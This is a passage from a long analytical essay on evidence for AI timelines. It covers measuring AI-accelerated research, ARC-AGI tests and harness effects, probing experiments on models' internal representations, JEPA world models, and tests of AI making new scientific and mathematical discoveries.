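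Naam could also question the index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, notes that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores. It also notes that Naam has tried rescaling the model's score. It suggests the jump may have been temporary if Anthropic used an unusually large amount of computing power for that model. METR's data count against a temporary jump, since later models kept up the pace, but they don't rule out inflated scores.

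### The measurement that would decide

Most of this disagreement is about how much more a research team achieves with current AI than without it, given the same computing power. A company could measure this by randomly assigning similar projects to teams with and without AI, giving each the same budget for experiments, and counting the improvements good enough to use in the next model. Under Cotra's formula, researchers who work seven times as fast would find about 2.6 times as many improvements, while those who work 1.3 times as fast would find 1.14 times as many, a difference that a trial of moderate size could detect.

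No leading company is likely to take AI away from half of its researchers for long. People who are used to AI might also work more slowly without it than they did before they had it, so comparing the two groups would exaggerate AI's benefit. It would be easier for Anthropic to ask its staff OpenAI's question about computing power and headcount, with having no AI as the alternative.

Records of how companies use computing power would directly test Tadepalli's first objection. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the purpose of each piece of work and the hours of chip time it uses. They want the records to verify a slowdown, but the records would also show whether experiments had grown faster than their old trend. METR had planned a related check on how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to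 Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

Researchers outside AI companies can measure less. In August METR published a study that used public records to examine whether discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms had sped up. This approach doesn't require a company's permission, but it can't show how quickly an AI company is improving its own models.

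Naam's objection would take longer to test because it concerns how the benefit changes as the easier improvements run out. Repeating the same trial every few months would show whether AI's contribution was still growing, and the index would show whether overall progress was growing with it. None of these measurements would test the step from SAR to TED-AI, which depends on how well AI learns work other than AI research.

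## Tests of learning unfamiliar tasks

An AI that can do AI research as well as the best researchers might still be slow to learn accountancy or nursing. The best-known tests of how well AI learns unfamiliar tasks grew out of *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of experience.

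### Skill and how a system gets it

Developers can, in Chollet's word, "buy" almost any level of skill at a single task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. The resulting score shows little about how the system would do at something else. In simplified form, Chollet's definition covers tasks that a system has learned to a given standard:

intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

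Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system encountered in practice. The full definition expresses all three quantities in bits of information, but nobody can calculate them exactly for a real system.

Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill level at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 10 million. A benchmark that measures only final skill would give them the same score, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent.

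A skill is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must be good at learning. A chess program may be strong because its programmers built in their own knowledge or because it played millions of practice games. A model that passes a medical exam may have trained on thousands of similar questions, so its score is weak evidence that it could quickly learn an unfamiliar job.

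*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence. A more important limit for forecasting, which Chollet agrees with, is that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want a known task performed. Tests of learning are therefore more relevant to HLMI and TED-AI, which include unfamiliar work, than to the automated coder.

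### Coloured grids

Chollet's paper came with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one task, green lines cross a black background, and any black area they enclose turns yellow. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside, so a wide education helps little.

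Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent.

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI for years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 0 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, reached 87.5 percent in a setting that used 172 times as much computation as its lower-compute one. The best models now score 98.5 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

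ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but needs more steps of reasoning. In one task, a key shows small shapes, with a different colour for each number of holes, and the solver has to count the holes in other shapes and recolour them to match. People take about five minutes per task. The foundation's human baseline of 100 percent means that at least two members of the public solved each task, not that a typical person would solve them all.

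In early 2025 no system scored above 5 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to IntuitionLabs. The best score in November 2026 was 95.8 percent, from OpenAI's GPT-6.2.

The cost per task has also fallen. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that the startup Poetiq had scored 54 percent at $30 per task, using software built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent at $2.74 per task, and 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at $2.33.

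Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24 percent at $0.20 per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent this year and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87 percent on four modest chips in twelve hours, which is 12 minutes of one chip's time for each of the 240 tasks.

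### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with short video games that the foundation designed for the test. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games have no text or instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what changes.

One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player might press a key, notice that one block moves, and infer that it is their character. They would then have to find out what stops the block, what happens when it meets a guard, and what ends the level. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

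The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people playing for the first time. The Decoder gives the formula used at launch for each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

An AI that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores 1 percent, so trying everything at random scores close to zero. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking between actions doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight.

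The human figure was originally the second-best result among ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says this gave luck too much weight, because in at least one level an early choice could rule out the shortest route. The foundation now uses the median among players who completed the level. If the second-best player needed 20 actions, the median player 30 and an AI 40, the change would raise the AI's score from 25 to 56 percent. The median is still a fairly demanding standard, since it leaves out everyone who gave up.

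At launch, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1 percent. The table shows the main results since then. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what information the model retains between moves. The foundation's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. A provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

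| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and the Opus 5 score from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

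ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Once a model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $18 for each game they completed, so Astra still cost roughly 20 times as much.

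### Memory and the harness

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability because it discarded the model's reasoning between moves. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9 percent with the older model's 7.8 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

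Memory raised Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 35.2 percent on the standard harness and 96.7 percent with the adapter. With maximum effort on the standard harness, it scored 62.7 percent. Much of its apparent inability to learn was therefore a failure to retain what it had already worked out.

Whether the adapter should count depends on the purpose of the test. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness, and it now reports both scores. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models. The adapter score seems more useful for forecasting what AI will do at work, because an employer would use the model with its memory switched on, and a human player also remembers the previous move.

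Results from a harness built for these games are weaker evidence that an AI model can learn, because the harness's designers may have done some of the learning for it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent called Tycho that scored 100 percent on the public games for $2,986. Tycho uses a separate component to build and test a working model of each game. The public games are also easier than the ones ARC Prize uses for official scores.

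### What a solved test shows

ARC puzzles have definite answers, so a developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, few in the private test would be unfamiliar. The foundation believes something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not companies intended it. It cites a passage of Gemini 3's reasoning in which the model correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC does, although the prompt showed the puzzle only as grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

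This shows that Gemini 3 had seen ARC material, but not how much of its score came from practice. The foundation designed its private games to differ from the public ones so that practice would help less. A company could still generate thousands of games with hidden rules and train a model on them. The model would then learn how to approach such games in general, which is a real skill but narrower than the ability to learn whatever a new job requires.

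Small systems give another reason to interpret the scores cautiously. According to ARC Prize, a network with 7 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presents a program with no neural network that scored 13 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each. In mid-2025 the best commercial model, Grok 4, had scored about 16 percent on ARC-AGI-2, at $2 to $4 per task. Neither small system could hold a conversation or write an email, so a similar score doesn't imply similar general ability.

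Heavy computation is now a weak objection to results on the grid puzzles, though it was a good one to o3's result in 2024, because offline entries now solve most of the puzzles in minutes. ARC-AGI-3 raises a different issue. A model can work through thousands of possible moves internally before making one, and the score ignores that computation. The score measures how little experience of the game a player needs, which is one part of Chollet's denominator. The benchmark deals with prior knowledge only by using games where such knowledge should be of little use.

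The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. Faisal reports that the new test will require inventing ideas, not just applying known ones. Critics can fairly say that the target keeps moving, though the foundation said in advance that it would. It describes the series as measuring whatever gap remains between AI and people, and it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games in that test have fixed rules and a definite end, and most take people only a few minutes.

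Still, the foundation's own predictions have been too cautious. An April 2026 version of its ARC-AGI-3 paper described highly efficient adaptation leading to major innovation as "well outside our reach". Five months later, Astra was learning the games with fewer actions than people need. The paper's claim about adaptation now looks much weaker, though the question of major innovation remains open.

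ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for AI for five years, ARC-AGI-2 for about 15 months at most, and ARC-AGI-3 for under six months with an adapter. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and models already reasoned well when the later tests came out. But if a forecast of late AGI relies on a test that AI currently fails, that evidence will probably go out of date quickly.

### Ten abilities and one average

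Chollet's tests examine one kind of ability in depth, while the battery in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, covers ten, again with a well-educated adult as the standard. It is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' most widely used classification of human mental abilities. Each ability is worth 10 points, so a system that matched the adult on all ten would score 100 percent.

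| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total rose 30 points in a little over two years. At that rate it would reach 100 percent around late 2028, but this extrapolation is unreliable. Mathematics and reading already had full marks and could add nothing more, while storing long-term memories had not improved at all.

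The memory test checks whether a model can learn something in one session and recall it in a later one. GPT-5 scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this weakness by giving models very long inputs, so the models can look back over earlier material without having learned it. Long inputs help with a day's work but become slow and expensive over months.

The equal weights are a choice rather than an empirical result, and for many jobs the lowest score may matter more than the average. A system with a zero for storing memories and full marks on everything else would score 90 percent, but it would not remember the previous day's work.

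GPT-5 is now well over a year old, so the table describes the models of 2025. Scoring a current model would also require deciding whether memory provided by the harness counts. The score would no longer be zero if the adapter's condensed history or a folder of notes counted as memory, but it might still be zero if only changes to the model's own parameters did.

### Learning that lasts

A test of continual learning has to give a model a sequence of tasks and check whether the earlier ones help with the later ones. LifelongAgentBench (2025) does this with tasks involving databases, operating systems and collections of linked facts, in which later tasks reuse skills from earlier ones. Giving models records of their past successes helped only to a limited extent, because many of the records were irrelevant and they soon filled the space available for input.

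CL-bench, from early 2026, tests the related ability to learn from unfamiliar material supplied with the question. Experts wrote 500 sets of material, such as the rules of an invented legal system, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025 and scored under 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, so its result here is weak evidence about models that now score above 90 percent on that test. CL-bench also doesn't test whether a model retains any of the material the next day.

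The ARC-AGI-3 agents provide more recent evidence. Frieder's system keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts, and it scored about 76 percent on the contest's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. The paper that won this year's ARC research prize describes a similar method, in which the model can search a complete record of what it saw and did. Notes and records can evidently replace built-in memory for a game that takes a person 20 minutes. A job that takes six months to learn would produce far more notes, and the model would have to identify which ones still mattered.

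### Which forecasts moved

Chollet's forecast has moved earlier. In August 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about five years away, which points to around 2030. He had shortened his estimate from ten years because models had begun to adapt to new problems while working on them. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", but did not attach a date to that remark. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents it as a criticism of the industry's reliance on large language models. ARC Prize's report on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls the model a step change in capability but gives no new date.

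Most other forecasters have not tied their dates to these tests. The AI Futures Project, for example, revised its forecast in November in response to METR's report on Anthropic, not to Astra's near-perfect score two months earlier. Metaculus users have a more direct reason to respond to such scores, since their question on weakly general AI includes learning a video game from limited play.

Success at short games should be some reason to revise a forecast like Patel's earlier one, of AI that learns on the job as easily as a person, because it removes one argument that models cannot learn from experience at all. A model that kept getting better at one company's work over several months without retraining would be a stronger reason.

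## Experiments on whether models build their own representations

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can work out how an unfamiliar game behaves, but not whether it formed an internal description of the game that it could use for anything else. To find that out, researchers look inside a network or teach it a related task. They have found that networks build representations of things nobody described to them, but often can't use those representations beyond the task they trained on.

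### Probes, interventions and new tasks

As a network processes an input, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A representation of something, such as a disc on a board, is a pattern in these numbers that changes when the thing changes.

Researchers look for such a representation by training a probe, a small program that reads a fact from the network's activations. They record the activations at many points in a game along with the true state of the board, train the probe on most of the records and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, the activations contain the information, though the network may not use it. A complex probe may also compute the answer itself, so researchers run it on an untrained network for comparison.

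An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change the activations until the probe reads a different board, then check whether the network's output changes to match.

Researchers can also give the network a few examples of a related task and see how it guesses the rest. If the network already represents the structure behind both tasks, its guesses should follow that structure.

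### A board inside a network

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small language model trained on Othello, in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap. The training data was 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The network was never given the board or the rules, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. When the researchers removed all games starting with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the rate was only 0.02 percent, so the network had not simply memorised games.

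A probe built from a small neural network misread 1.7 percent of squares in the best layer, compared with about 26 percent when applied to an untrained network. Simpler, linear probes got more than 20 percent wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that linear probes work if they are trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white. A probe can therefore fail because researchers are looking for the wrong description.

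Li and colleagues then flipped single discs in the encoded board. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors in predicting the legal moves on the edited board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well on positions that no legal game can reach, which can't have appeared in training. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99 percent accuracy.

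### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts planets' positions has learned the law governing their motion. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Newton's law gives the force between a sun and a planet as:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

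Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network further on examples of this force. They included two force values from each test orbit, which left only the effect of distance to work out. Software then searched for the formula that best described the network's outputs. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. None was Newton's, and some left out distance. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

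The same team tested Othello networks by giving each board an arbitrary label and training the network on 100 labelled examples. The networks often gave different labels to move lists that led to the same board, and tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. They had learned enough of the board to choose a legal move, which was all that their original training had rewarded. This knowledge still transferred to some extent. After training on moves, one network learned to identify which player had more discs with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for an identical network trained from scratch.

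Vafa and colleagues also gave three commercial models from mid-2025 the force at 10 of 450 points on an orbit, without telling them it was a force. Most of the models' estimates for the other points were poor. This is weak evidence about current models, which could probably write a program to fit the curve.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the orbit network's failure to its design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary continuous coordinates, added noise during training to make predictions more stable, and varied how many past positions the network could see. Probes then found different physics in different networks:

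| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given 100 positions fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton, while the one given two positions computed the force. Standard networks can therefore represent Newton's law, but the researchers chose two positions because they already knew that two were enough to apply it. The network given 100 positions also made better predictions, so a developer who selected for accuracy would have rejected the one that computed the force. Liu and colleagues used probes and did not repeat the transfer test, so they haven't shown that the representation of the force would carry over to a new task.

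### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull in different ways. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other to copy that picture, using the standard method of making many small adjustments towards a target.

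In the bred network, the skull's symmetry appears in early layers, and separate parts control features such as the mouth. Changing a single connection can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, the two sides stay separate until the last layer, and changing any connection distorts the picture.

Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation fractured, because it stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others. They suspect that large models have the same problem. As an example, they cite GPT-3, which correctly added up numbers of pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts but got the total wrong in all three attempts with chickens, ducks and geese.

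Six attempts with a model from 2020 are weak evidence, and a network that draws one picture differs greatly from a language model. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors become less common as models grow, but argue that the fractures may remain inside the models. If so, better answers can't refute the hypothesis, and only experiments on a model's internals can test it.

### Swapping France for China

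The strongest such experiment on large models is in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026). For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of activations that, averaged over a thousand texts, made the model more likely to produce that word later. They could then replace one word's pattern with another's.

In one experiment, researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the calculation, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports that such swaps produced the intended answer for 70 percent of two-step questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, both from late 2025.

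Another experiment tested directly for fracture. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, using the same edit each time. All four answers changed to the correct ones for China. If the model had stored a separate representation of France for each kind of question, the edit should have changed at most one answer.

The swap worked less consistently across the full set of 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Failures were most common where the original pattern was weak. The model may have been using a representation that the method can't find, or it may handle numbers in separate pieces, as Kumar and colleagues would expect.

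When the researchers deleted the strongest of these patterns, the model still wrote fluently and found facts in a passage, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared. In another test, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped its pattern for Spanish with the one for French. The model then called the passage French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently had more than one representation of the language, and only one was available for general reasoning.

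### Real, local and good for prediction

These results are compatible because training rewards accurate predictions, and a network can often predict well without the representation that another task would need. Dividing Newton's force by the planet's mass gives its acceleration:

acceleration = F / m₂ = G × m₁ / r²

The planet's own mass cancels out, so a network can predict the orbit without representing that mass, but it needs the mass to calculate the force. An ellipse fitted to past positions is a real representation of the orbit and predicts well, but it isn't a law of force.

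The range of training tasks probably matters too. The orbit network had one task, whereas a language model trains on text that mentions France in thousands of contexts, so a single pattern that serves all of them is worth learning. Language models have more difficulty with concepts that weren't in their training data. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models form representations of meanings defined only in the prompt, but often can't use them for other tasks. The paper calls such representations "inert". A model that moves to an unfamiliar job would depend on concepts it hadn't seen in training, which weakens the France result as evidence that models can learn new domains.

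### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that models have to learn abstract representations from video and from the effects of actions. In a 2022 paper, he proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA (*RoboJEPA*, 2026). While most video models predict pixels, a JEPA predicts a representation of what comes next. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) explains that a JEPA therefore needn't use capacity on details such as changing light.

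The version for robots has two main parts. An encoder, E, turns an image into a representation, and a predictor, P, estimates how an action will change it. Training reduces this error:

error = distance between P(E(image now), action) and E(image later)

A network could bring the error to zero by giving every image the same representation. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) describes how researchers prevent this collapse by adding a term to the training objective that keeps the representations informative. To plan, the robot runs many sequences of actions through the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the representation of a goal image.

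The best-known result comes from V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), it trained on more than a million hours of internet video and only 62 hours of robot data. It could then move objects with a robot arm, without any data from that arm or training for the task. Planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with four minutes for a model that generated pixels.

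Newer experiments have found limits to the representations that models build. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) tested a model that could already push a single object into place. With several small objects in view, it succeeded in under 1 percent of trials, and probes could not recover the objects' positions from its representation. When most of the picture stays still, a network can predict well without representing the few parts that move. After the encoder was repaired, the model's success rate on the medium and hard tasks reached 25 percent when instructions were given in stages.

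*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) examined three models that plan with learned representations and found that a model could succeed at a control task without capturing how its environment worked. Predicting representations instead of pixels evidently does not remove the problem that Vafa and colleagues found in their work on orbits. These results come from robot arms and simulated control tasks, so they can't yet show whether LeCun's design would reach any of the milestones sooner than language models.

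### What would move a forecast

No leading forecast appears to use experiments of this kind. The AI Futures Model and Kwa's smaller model have no term for the quality of representations, and the AGI questions from LEAP and Metaculus are about performance. Kumar and colleagues come closest to connecting such results to forecasts. They warn that if fracture holds back generalisation and continual learning, "many lofty expectations will remain unmet", but they give no dates.

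The existing results would also be hard for forecasters to use, because each experiment tests different networks and uses a different measure. To measure a trend, researchers would need to run the same test on successive models. For example, they could use only a short text and a few observations to teach each new model an invented physics in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance. They could then ask the model for orbits, forces and escape speeds, and check whether one edit to its representation of the law changed all three.

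Steady improvement on such a test would be a warning that AI able to learn unfamiliar work may arrive sooner than expected. If successive models still failed to use new concepts while benchmark scores kept rising, that would reassure anyone worried about an early arrival. It would also count against the assumption in Kwa's model that enough effective compute will automate almost any research task. This result would be a better reason to delay a forecast for TED-AI than for the automated coder, which depends less on unfamiliar problems.

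## New discoveries as a test of going beyond training data

Training data can't contain the answer to a question if nobody knew the answer when the text was written. Testing a model on new discoveries therefore avoids leaked answers, a problem that affects almost every benchmark. Researchers can train a model only on old text and see whether it reaches a discovery that people made later, or they can give a current model an unsolved problem.

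A new answer isn't always impressive, because it can come from a well-known method. For example, a short program can use the method taught in school to multiply two 30-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before. A new discovery shows that the answer wasn't in a model's training data, but the method may have been. Disagreements about the discoveries of 2026 are therefore mostly about how much of the method was new.

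### Relativity from the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis proposed the best-known cut-off test in an interview in Bangalore on 17 February 2026, according to Zaruko's *The Einstein Test*. In The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he suggested that someone "train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911" and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said.

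General relativity explains gravity as a curving of space and time. By 1911 much of what Einstein needed was in print, including special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces and his own idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same to someone in a closed room. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds a century (a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicts. A model would have to identify these ideas and observations as related and find equations that connected them. Examiners could check whether the equations gave the right figure for Mercury.

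### Models trained on old text

Several groups have built models that could be tested this way. *History LLMs* describes a family of models from 2025 trained on 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of newspapers, books, letters and government documents from before 1913. The project's Ranke-4B has four billion parameters.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, the cutoff for the US public domain at the time. Its developers used a program to remove documents that mentioned later things, but some got through. Later text can get in when a library records the wrong date for a book, or when an old book has a modern introduction. An earlier, smaller version had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws he signed,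 and the 13-billion-parameter version has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

The knowledge of later events that leaked into talkie is patchy. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. A leak can therefore go unnoticed in conversation and still help talkie answer a particular question. Modern ideas can also get in through current models, which helped train talkie to hold a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, graded its answers.

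Levine and colleagues tested whether talkie and smaller models like it could learn to program in Python, a language from the 1990s, from a few examples in the prompt. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved some, but every correct answer was a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a one-character change could also turn up by luck in 100 attempts.

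They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better than talkie on average, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead on knowledge questions. Poor transcription probably explains some of the rest. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine scans of old pages learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

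For now, neither success nor failure on Hassabis's test would show much. If talkie failed to derive a later theory, it would probably be because the model is weak, since models of its size trained on modern text don't discover new physics either. If it succeeded, people would suspect that later text had leaked into its training data. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of text from before 1931, enough to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. By comparison, Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. A 1911 cutoff would leave even less old text, so there may not be enough to train a model strong enough for the test.

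In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used further training to suppress what modern models knew about a famous algorithm, then asked them to reinvent it. The models failed on nearly half of the algorithms, and those they recovered tended to be simple. Even without the extra training, preventing a model from writing the algorithm's name lowered the success rate by 19 to 39 percent. A name contains no reasoning, so the models had apparently been relying on memory. The results date from April 2026, before the strongest models of the autumn, and suppressing knowledge doesn't reliably remove all of it.

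### From known answers to open problems

Testing AI on open problems doesn't require old text or weaker models. Before 2026 the closest substitute was FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems with unpublished answers. Todd gives the best scores as 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On Tier 4, the hardest part, the best score was about 5 percent at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

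The people who wrote those problems already knew the answers, so even a perfect score wouldn't be a discovery. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having new insights. But AI was solving famous open problems in the same month that it reached the top of Tier 4.

One of the clearest examples is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n switches, each on or off, and a list of conditions that each involve three switches. The solver has to say whether any setting meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that any method would need at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

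Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method on 16 October with no human input. The number of steps the method needs grows more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ for every constant c > 0, which refutes the exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI released its own refutation ten days later, with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers then posted simpler proofs within days. Many published results had assumed the hypothesis, so a model that simply followed the expectations in its training data would have looked for a proof that no such method existed.

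Anthropic's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, posted on 2 December, is only five pages long. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. The problem asked whether something similar holds for all bounded linear operators, a broad class of transformations, in a space with infinitely many dimensions: does each one keep some smaller closed subspace within itself? An internal model found an operator that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, as the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

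### The Riemann hypothesis

A person did much more of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. It implies that the number of primes up to X never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √X. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude.

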